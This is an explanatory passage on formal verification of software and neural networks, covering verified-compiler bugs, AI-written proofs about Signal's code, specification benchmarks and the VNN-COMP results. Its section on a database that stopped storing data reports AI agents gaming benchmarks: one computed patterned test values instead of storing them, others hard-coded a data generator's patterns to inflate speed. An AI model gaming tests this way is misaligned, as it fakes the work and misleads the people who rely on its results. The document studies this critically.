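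Earlier studies found much the same pattern. In the study that Gopinathan compared with his own, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They found more than 325 bugs in all. In CompCert, six of the bugs made it produce wrong code because of mistakes in its unverified front end, which reads the source program. One of them involved the expression

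−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is 1 if x is not zero, and 0 otherwise. Since −1 is less than either, the comparison should always be true, but CompCert's result was false because it compared the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits of an instruction. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, rejected the resulting code, so the error did no harm. The team also made the compiler crash a handful of times. But after about six years of processor time, the team had found no wrong code from the version of CompCert then in development, while it had found some from every other compiler in the study. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports by extending the proof to part of the front end.

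Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which have to keep data consistent across several computers even when messages go missing or machines fail. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Some could crash servers or give clients wrong results. Eleven were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk.

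| Software | Bugs in unverified code | Bugs in specifications, models or proofs | Bugs in verification tools | Bugs in the verified code itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues), not counting crashes | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column support Bhargavan's view of what proofs are good for. The numbers are not error rates, though, because the researchers chose where to look and the projects differ greatly in size. Fonseca and colleagues thought it was right to concentrate on the interfaces, and built a tool for testing them that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

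### Signal's code, down to machine instructions

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced in November 2026, leaves less unverified code around a proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it on libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, and reasoned about machine instructions for 64-bit ARM processors. According to DeepMind's account in Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, AI models and people wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof in a four-week project.

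The theorems cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the Triple Ratchet, which changes the keys as it continues. They establish four kinds of property:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the key that two people agree on at the start.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from someone really does.
- Forward secrecy: a thief who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
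- Post-compromise security: a conversation becomes private again after a thief loses access to the device.

Signal gets forward secrecy by putting each key through a one-way function to make the next, then deleting the old one. For post-compromise security, it regularly mixes in fresh secrets that someone who stole an earlier key has not seen. A program that follows this design can still lose either property if it keeps an old key in memory or uses the same "fresh" secret twice. Most earlier proofs about such protocols covered only the design, not the code.

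The proofs come in two forms. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so that only someone with the right key can read a message, and covers everything an attacker could do by intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. A computational proof more realistically allows the attacker to be any program with limited computing time, and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its building blocks, such as the cipher. Both rest on assumptions about those building blocks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs apply to attackers with ordinary computers, and only a symbolic proof covers handshake secrecy against a future quantum computer. The guarantee against quantum attack therefore relies on the more idealised kind of proof.

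The agents found no new flaws in the code they examined. To test the method, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program, and the agents proved that each altered version violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is good evidence that the specifications are strong enough to exclude some real mistakes, but two bugs are a small sample, and the test did not involve the computational theorems.

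A proof like this would rule out several kinds of flaw found in libcrux. The agents' proofs count only if Lean's kernel checks them against the approved specification, so a project that follows this rule cannot present an unfinished proof or a false lemma as proved. Translation errors like those Kobeissi looked for in hax cannot arise either, because the proof is about the compiled program rather than a translation of the Rust code into a proof language. The proof would also rule out Rust compiler errors that break one of the properties.

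Verification covers wrappers only if they are part of the compiled program. DeepMind verified a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, key generation and the use of several devices among the omissions. The proof also excludes the phone apps, and its results apply to them only if they run the protocol code unchanged. The confidentiality theorems rule out a repeated nonce that exposes messages in the verified program, but not the same mistake in an app's own code.

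The endianness bug might well go undetected. None of the four properties requires messages to arrive, so a program that could not decrypt anything might satisfy all of them. Even a theorem that decryption works, like lean-zip's round trip, could hold for each of two versions of a program when neither can read what the other has written. The specification would have to require the same byte order in every version to rule this out.

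The specifications could still be wrong and the assumptions unsound. The proofs rest on security specifications and a formal model of ARM machine code, together about 26,000 lines, which Lean cannot check against reality. That is about 0.4% of the length of the proof, but still a lot to read carefully. A mistake in the model would be the same kind of error as libcrux's wrong description of Intel's multiplication. If the assumptions about building blocks extend to the code that implements them, a bug like the one in the SHA-3 routine would also go undetected.

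Neither Cryspen's proofs nor DeepMind's rule out side channels, through which a program reveals secrets by the time it takes or the power it uses. Bhargavan notes that a compiler can add a branch that depends on a secret to source code that always runs for the same time. A proof about the source would not show this, and he hopes to work with researchers who analyse compiled programs. A proof about machine code could describe the branch, but its formal model would also have to include what an attacker can observe by timing the program.

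## Turning what people want into a formal specification

For the proofs about Signal, a published protocol already described what the code should do, and human experts reviewed every specification. Most requests for software are a few sentences of ordinary language, which somebody has to turn into formulas. In 2026, several research groups tested whether AI models can write these formulas, along with the code and the proof.

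### Tasks that come with a specification

The benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025 skips this step by giving the AI model a formal specification and asking it for a program and a proof. It has 12,504 tasks (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean). The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. Together, nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

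The models received no plain-language task descriptions. When the team added descriptions to one group of tasks, the results did not improve significantly. A high score therefore shows that a model can satisfy a formula, whether or not the formula expresses what people wanted. The Lean figure leaves out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, which more often allow trivial solutions. At least one model solved 42% of those tasks, compared with 27% of the rest.

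These rates are out of date, but newer scores mostly come from different tasks. VeriContest, published in May 2026, has 946 programming-contest problems for Verus. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 92% of them, but found a proof for only 14% when given the code and the specification. The 14% figure is probably a poor guide to what AI models could do by the end of 2026, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since obtained millions of lines of proof. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean tasks. In its first evaluation, in 2025, AI models completed only one task from start to finish. The best agents now succeed on about 96%, excluding tasks built on faulty premises.

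As models get better at proving, the meaning of a benchmark score depends more on the quality of the specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which re-ran part of the September 2025 benchmark, kept only 423 of the Lean tasks, excluding the rest because of their specifications. *VeriBench* has coding agents write their own theorems about a program and compares these theorems with a reference set. Three agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, scored at most 0.11 out of 1 for coverage of the reference theorems.

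### Running a specification to find its faults

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and asked them to write only a specification for each. Each specification has a precondition, which states which inputs are valid, and a postcondition, which states which outputs are correct for a valid input.

To grade the answers, the team ran each specification on cases where the correct verdict was already known. A Verus specification is a logical statement that a computer can't normally execute, so the team extended a Verus feature that compiles such statements into ordinary Rust. For example, "no earlier position holds k" becomes a loop that checks each earlier position. Each problem had about 230 cases on average. Many came from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that contestants submit to try to break each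 other's programs. If Codeforces refused a hack as invalid input, the precondition should reject it too. If a hack made a program give a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer.

The team illustrates the possible faults with a simple request to return the first position of the number k in a sorted list, or −1 if k is not in the list. Positions start at 0.

| Faulty specification | Case that exposes it | What goes wrong |
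|---|---|---|
| Each number in the list must be larger than the one before | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | It refuses a valid input |
| The list may be in any order | The list 3, 2, 3 | It allows an invalid input |
| The output must be a position that holds k | Searching 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 for 24, with the output −1 | It rejects a correct output |
| The output may be any position that holds k | Searching the same list for 20, with the output 3 | It accepts a wrong output, since 20 first occurs at position 1 |

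Two of these faults mainly cause trouble for honest programmers. If the list may be in any order, nobody can prove that a fast search designed for sorted lists is correct, and if −1 is never allowed, no program can satisfy the specification. The other two faults let bad programs through. Accepting any position that holds k does this directly, while the effect of excluding lists with repeated numbers is less obvious: a program can return anything for such a list and still have a valid proof.

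A precondition can even exclude every input. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI tool had to formalise a deliberately false step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and the false step becomes provable.

With a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every case for 78% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51%. Three open-weight models scored between 22% and 26%, partly because much of what they wrote did not compile.

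Testing specifications on cases they should reject made a large difference to the scores. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had used only valid inputs and correct outputs. For nearly one problem in five, its specification accepted everything it should and also something it shouldn't. Some of its failures are hard to attribute to misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153. One likely reason for the gap is that a program only has to produce one right answer for each input, while a specification also has to exclude all the wrong ones.

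The agents' mistakes included omitting an input guarantee stated in the problem, and accepting pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem required pairs without one. Gemini wrote a needlessly complicated condition about intervals that rejected valid answers. Asking an AI model to look for such mistakes helps only somewhat. When GPT-5.3-Codex checked 191 of its own faulty specifications, it passed 49 as correct.

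### Two versions of the same condition

In November, *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to Lean. It pairs each postcondition with a version that a computer can run, and a theorem states that the two agree for every valid input and every output. Once someone has proved the theorem, the original postcondition can be tested on any number of cases without a separate proof for each.

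Running tests takes little compute, so the team could use the results as a reward to train two open-weight models. On 300 problems kept out of the training data, the larger model's first-attempt success rate rose from 4.5% to 66%, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5 and 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this lead may come from practice with the required format and with the AI judges that helped decide which answers to accept. On Verina, a benchmark built by another group, the lead over Claude Opus 5 was smaller, at 85% to 78%.

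The paper reports in unusual detail what its own checks miss. Two members of the team reviewed 100 specifications that had passed and found ten of them wrong. All ten errors were in the precondition, which the theorem about the two postconditions doesn't cover. One member also reviewed the 300 test problems and found errors in 21, although all 300 had passed the tests and the judges. The reviewer counted nine errors in which both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so the theorem that the versions agree was true but didn't expose the error.

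### Asking the person who wants the program

A proof checker cannot check whether a specification matches what the user intended. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user might expect 1, 2, 3, 4, and another might expect 1, 3, 4, with every copy of the repeated number removed. The English allows both readings, so an AI model has to guess which one the user meant.

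Agarwal and colleagues could grade specifications automatically because Codeforces had already determined which answers were right. Someone who asks for a new program has no such answers to check a specification against, so the benchmark scores are a limited guide to everyday use.

The user alone doesn't always determine what is correct, though. For an encryption library, the published standard defines what is correct, whatever a particular customer had in mind. A bank's customers and regulators have a say in its rules for transfers. People also often haven't thought about unusual cases, so a question about one may lead them to form an intention for the first time. None of this lets a machine decide alone, so Lahiri's practical proposals still apply. They are designed to learn as much as possible from a few easy questions and examples.

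One of his examples shows how this works. Suppose somebody asks for the elements that two lists, a and b, have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny that amounts to this:

for every x, if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b

no element occurs twice in the result

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any a and b, just as it satisfied the first sorting specification.

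An ordinary test does not reveal the fault. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 the right answer is 2, 3, and the specification accepts it. Lahiri therefore also changes the answer and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. This one accepts 2 alone, and it accepts the empty list. Replacing "if … then" with "if and only if" repairs it, because every shared element must then appear. (Lahiri calls a specification complete when it rejects wrong answers, while Agarwal and colleagues call that soundness, so their results are easy to confuse.)

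The repaired specification still contains a guess. The lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 share the number 2 twice, so the user might want 2, 2 as the answer, but the specification allows only a single 2. If that is wrong, asking the user will reveal it. Testing the specification with altered answers won't, because somebody has to know the right answer before altering it. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Here it could ask whether 2, 2 is right. The answer rules out some of the candidates and gives the project a permanent test.

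In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs when they used TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Finding the inputs that matter would be much harder for a large program, because TiCoder would have to generate and compare many versions of the entire program.

### Choosing between two readings

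In July, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, combined such questions with other checks in a tool called Monty. It translates English statements about Java code into assertions that a computer can run. One example concerns a method that inserts an element into a list. The English statement is that, for any valid index, the list holds the new element at that index afterwards. Monty proceeds in four steps:

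1. A language model writes several candidate assertions.
2. A test generator runs the code on many inputs. This shows which candidates compile, which ones crash and which ones are true of the code.
3. A language model translates each candidate back into English, and the tool compares the result with the original, clause by clause.
4. If two good candidates remain, one true of the code and one not, the tool finds a case in which they differ and asks the user about it.

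Translating back into English revealed that one candidate required the index to be less than the length of the list, which misses insertion at the end, where the index equals the length. Another candidate matched the English but crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object". Monty would ask the user about that case.

Monty keeps candidate assertions that the code violates because, if the code has a bug, the candidate that fits it best may be the one that hides the bug. Many earlier tools assumed that the right assertion must be true of the code. Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 statements about 22 Java classes. With a fairly small language model, the share of correct answers rose from 75% to 92% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. A program that knew the right assertion answered Monty's questions in place of a user. Real users would make some mistakes,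 so the gain from asking them is probably smaller.

### A slow program as the specification

Another remedy, which de Moura recommends, is to write the specification as a program so simple that its correctness is easy to see. To find the elements that lists a and b share, the program could go through a and keep each number that also occurs in b, skipping repeats. This is very slow on long lists, but a programmer can compare it with a faster program on millions of random inputs or prove that the two always agree. A program that always returns the empty list would fail at once, because the simple program returns 2, 3 for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. A user who can't read formulas can also run the simple program and look at the results.

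Tolmach and Klaus recommend a similar use of formal models. A programmer can run the model and the real program on the same generated inputs, which is an easy way to find places where the model describes the code incorrectly.

A slow program used as a specification often specifies too much. This one returns the shared elements in the order of list a, though the user may not care about the order. A faster program that returned 3, 2 would count as wrong unless the comparison ignored order. A specification that follows an algorithm's steps may also repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues had AI judges reject postconditions that merely restated a solution. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether specifications should be executable. Pairing a formula with a runnable version, as Wang and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise.

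Neither version helps if both come from the same misreading. An AI model that thinks the user wants every repeat will write a slow program that returns 2, 2 and a formula that requires that output. The remedy is still to show the user 2, 2 and ask whether that is what they want.

### The database that stopped storing data

An AI agent made a database about six times faster by no longer storing data, which passed its tests but defeated their purpose. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports this example from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica at the AI Conference. The database was a key-value store, which saves each value under a name, called a key, and returns it on request. The agent noticed that the values in the test data followed a pattern, so its program calculated each value when the benchmark requested it instead of saving it.

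Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps that such an agent can exploit. A requirement gap arises when the written requirements leave out something that people care about. In this case, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever users give it. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use, where values don't follow a predictable pattern. Lorica notes that closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other. For instance, adding a sentence about storage to the requirements would not have helped if the tests had still used the same predictable values.

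A formal specification could deal with both in this case:

for every key k and value v, if v was the last value written under k, then reading k returns v

A proof of this covers every value, including random ones that no program could calculate from the key, so the database would have to store them. Tests with random values would also have exposed the trick, as would comparing the database with a slow program that adds every pair to the end of a list and searches backwards. The formula still doesn't require data to survive a power failure, which people expect of a database, so a program that kept everything only in memory would satisfy it.

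Agents can also exploit a benchmark when the software comes with a proof. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database engine that AI agents wrote and formally verified. Its developers reported that it answered queries 22 to 61 times as fast as two established engines, Umbra and DuckDB. By the post's calculation, Umbra needs about 540 milliseconds on one machine for the benchmark's 22 queries, and reading the data from memory alone takes about 280 milliseconds. A legitimate speedup over Umbra could therefore hardly exceed a factor of two without better compression.

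The agents had prepared special data structures for individual queries while loading the data. In a second mode without these structures, the speedup was only about threefold, and there the agents had hard-coded patterns from the benchmark's data generator. For example, the generator always puts customer number k in row k − 1, so the program can go straight to that row. The code does check that the data follow the pattern, so its answers can be correct and the proof valid. But the developers advertised speed, and some of that speed depended on a pattern that another company's customer list might not follow.

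## Proving properties of trained neural networks

A specification of a trained neural network only has to relate inputs to outputs, without mentioning the weights. This is easy when the inputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance ρ in feet to another aircraft, the direction θ to that aircraft, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft in feet per second. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

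Katz and colleagues, who published the hardness result for ReLU networks in 2017, also stated ten properties for ACAS Xu. The third concerns an aircraft that is close, straight ahead and approaching:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

The angles are in radians, so a ψ close to 3.14 means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. A machine can check this property as written, but it is narrow. At these speeds the aircraft cover the remaining distance in less than a second, so a turn may well come too late. A network that always advised a strong left turn would also satisfy the property.

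*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking the ten properties originally took from seconds to days, and that some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property holds in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

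### Local robustness

Networks that recognise images rarely have properties like this, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a cat. Verifiers instead start from one image, x₀, whose correct label c somebody already knows. They then require the network to give the same label to every image close to it:

for every x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x) has the label c

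Here xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the image, and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. The formula describes local robustness, the most widely studied property of neural networks. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or go up or down by one of its 255 brightness steps, the formula covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images (a number with 1,466 digits), all of which look the same to a person.

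The formula assumes that c is the correct label. If it only required the label to stay the same, a network that labeled every image "cat" would be perfectly robust. Even with correct labels, that network would satisfy the formula for every picture of a cat, so robustness is informative only alongside accuracy.

Training a network to be robust usually lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained image classifiers to be robust. One trained for changes of up to 2/255 labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove local robustness for 66%. When trained for changes of up to 8/255, the same design labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove local robustness for 35%.

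### Bounds and cases

A verifier cannot try all these images, so it calculates with ranges. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and consider a network with two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU(z) is max(0, z), as before. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. The simplest method, bound propagation, passes ranges from one step to the next, as a static analyser does. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(−x), so y lies between 0 and 2. That is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method has allowed both units to reach 1 together, although one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1.

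Splitting the problem by the sign of x removes the difficulty:

1. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off, so y = x, which is at most 1.
2. If x is below 0, the first unit is off, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

In both cases y is at most 1, so it never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation alone is sound, meaning it never proves a false limit, because the true value of y always lies within the range it computes. It is also incomplete, since it could not prove the true limit of 1.5. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and a standard method either proves the property for that case or finds a counterexample. For instance, the claim that y is at most 0.9 fails at x = 1.

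Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. CROWN bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These lines add up to 1, so y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. The advantage grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with simple ranges. This made no practical difference to a two-layer network, but it loosened the final bounds of a six-layer network by more than 700.

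The strongest tools combine such bounds with splitting, a method known as branch and bound. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off, yet the winning tool often needs only about two seconds. Bounds can show that a unit is on, or off, for every input in the region, so the tool does not need to split on it. If the bounds prove the property after, say, three splits, the tool can skip all further combinations within that case.

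How well verification works depends on how the network represents its function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that units that were always on or always off can be either, depending on the input, while the network's output stays the same. The rewritten network is harder to verify, much as y = x − x was harder for an analyser to handle than y = 0.

Memory also limits verification, because the weights and the bounds normally have to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. Checking a small network with this layer on a batch of inputs needed about 27 gigabytes on one processor, or half as much on each of two.

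### The verification competitions

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, led by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In 2026 there were thirteen, and the main track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups called benchmarks.

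A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict costs 150, and "unknown" or running out of time scores nothing. The best tool on each benchmark then receives 100, and the others receive a score in proportion. These are the results for the main track:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
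| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The runner-up is more surprising. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It came close to a tool that several university groups had developed over years, and it made no mistakes that the organisers could detect.

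The winner proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, leaving 209 instances (6%) unsolved. All but 19 of these came from five image-recognition benchmarks. The 6% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove the easy cases. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 ordinary test cases for his six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case, and it ran out of time on 5%. He then chose 60 cases of varying difficulty for the competition, and the winner solved 38 of them in the time allowed.

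The largest network had 138 million parameters (essentially weights) and is a well-known image classifier called VGG-16. The properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 numbers in an image. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Much smaller networks gave it more trouble:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
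| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The size of the input region, the number of undecided units and the kind of calculation matter at least as much.

### Wrong verdicts from sound methods

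Most of these tools use methods that are sound in theory, but eight of the thirteen gave wrong verdicts. The totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples are less dangerous because anyone can expose them by running the network. Agate's author attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the samples stay within the limit, so its developer describes those verdicts as unsound.

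Two benchmarks test for such mistakes. One encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, using the same link between ReLU units and logic as the hardness proof, so the organisers know every answer in advance. CORA got one answer wrong and SuperSimple got fourteen wrong. The other, SoundnessBench, contains properties with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 instances and got the remaining one wrong. Because of the penalty for that error, it lost first place on the benchmark to Vibecheck, which solved only 53.

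For most instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that claims a violation, provided its counterexample is valid. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. The scoring discourages guessing, because a tool that guesses has to be right 15 times out of 16 to avoid a negative score, but there is no penalty for guessing "proved" when no tool can find a counterexample.

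On the vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Before the competition, the benchmark's designers had removed every case for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining cases may not reveal unsound tools. The 200 properties may all hold, since the attack found no counterexamples to them, but ACT's verdicts are weak evidence that it proved them, because it gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks.

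Most network verifiers have nothing like a proof assistant's kernel, so a user has to trust the whole tool. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, users have to trust thousands of lines of verifier code, which in Vibecheck's case an AI model wrote.

### When the proof and the computer do different arithmetic

Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000 because the format has too few digits to store the difference. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and two computers that add them in different orders can produce slightly different outputs from the same weights and image.

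Rounding matters when a network's output can come close to the limit being proved. The two-unit network above satisfies "y is at most 1", and its maximum is exactly 1. In a larger network with the same exact maximum, rounding might produce 1.0000001. The proof about exact numbers would be correct, but the network would still break the limit when run with rounding.

Earlier competitions dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this loosens the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the looser one. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed program. If that output misses the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the organisers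 still award points for the counterexample but do not penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They concede that this is a compromise, and that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

For someone using a network, a better way to handle rounding error is to prove a bound with a safety margin. If rounding can change y by at most 0.0001, a proof in exact arithmetic that y is at most 1.4999 guarantees that the computed value is at most 1.5. Someone still has to establish how large the rounding error can be. PyRAT's developers say that its results allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not make this claim for graphics processors, which large networks need.

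### Transformers and language models

Case splitting cannot make a transformer linear, because attention multiplies two numbers, q and k, that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the field as still "at a very early stage".

Verifiers therefore put a flat surface above the product and another below it. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two possible upper bounds are

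qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3 and the second gives −1, which is exact. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. An earlier method always used the first bound. Liu and colleagues' tool, BuFFeT, blends the two and adjusts the blend separately for each product until the proof succeeds or time runs out. On transformers with six layers, it could prove robustness for changes up to 3.6 times as large as before. On one dataset, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses adjustable bounds and reports an advantage that grows in deeper networks.

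BuFFeT's models judge whether a review is positive or negative. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and each proof covers small changes to the numbers for one word, rather than the replacement of that word with another. Most of the resulting lists do not correspond to any word.

The largest language model in this work is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether GPT-2's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. They certified that the predicted token stays ahead of the next 19 most likely tokens for 45 of 50 texts, and ahead of all others in the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for 20 of the 50.

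These certificates are weaker than proofs. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation and must allow for the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues estimated that error from samples and doubled it, rather than use a strict but looser limit. They searched for counterexamples to 450 results on GPT-2 and a smaller model and found none, which is good evidence but not a guarantee for every input in the region.

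The region is also tiny. The changes it allowed were, by the team's calibration, 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certificates for GPT-2 therefore cover no other text, not even one with a single word replaced. They show that minute numerical differences don't change the prediction, but they don't show that the model responds sensibly to a rephrased question.

Zhang and colleagues' results about GPT-2's first layer are strict and perhaps more useful. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads, components that each decide which earlier tokens to draw on, as detectors of repeated words. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, the team tried to prove that the token each head draws on most stays the same under small changes. They succeeded in all 60 cases for one head and in only one case for the other. The method is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove something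 true, so the second head may be steadier than this result suggests. Still, the contrast is large for two heads that researchers had put in the same category.

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, notes that language models in use can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is at least 800 times as many as this version of GPT-2, and over a million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The GPT-2 certificates also cover only one token, while a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. In addition, nobody has written the formula that a good answer should satisfy.

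### What a proof about nearby inputs is worth

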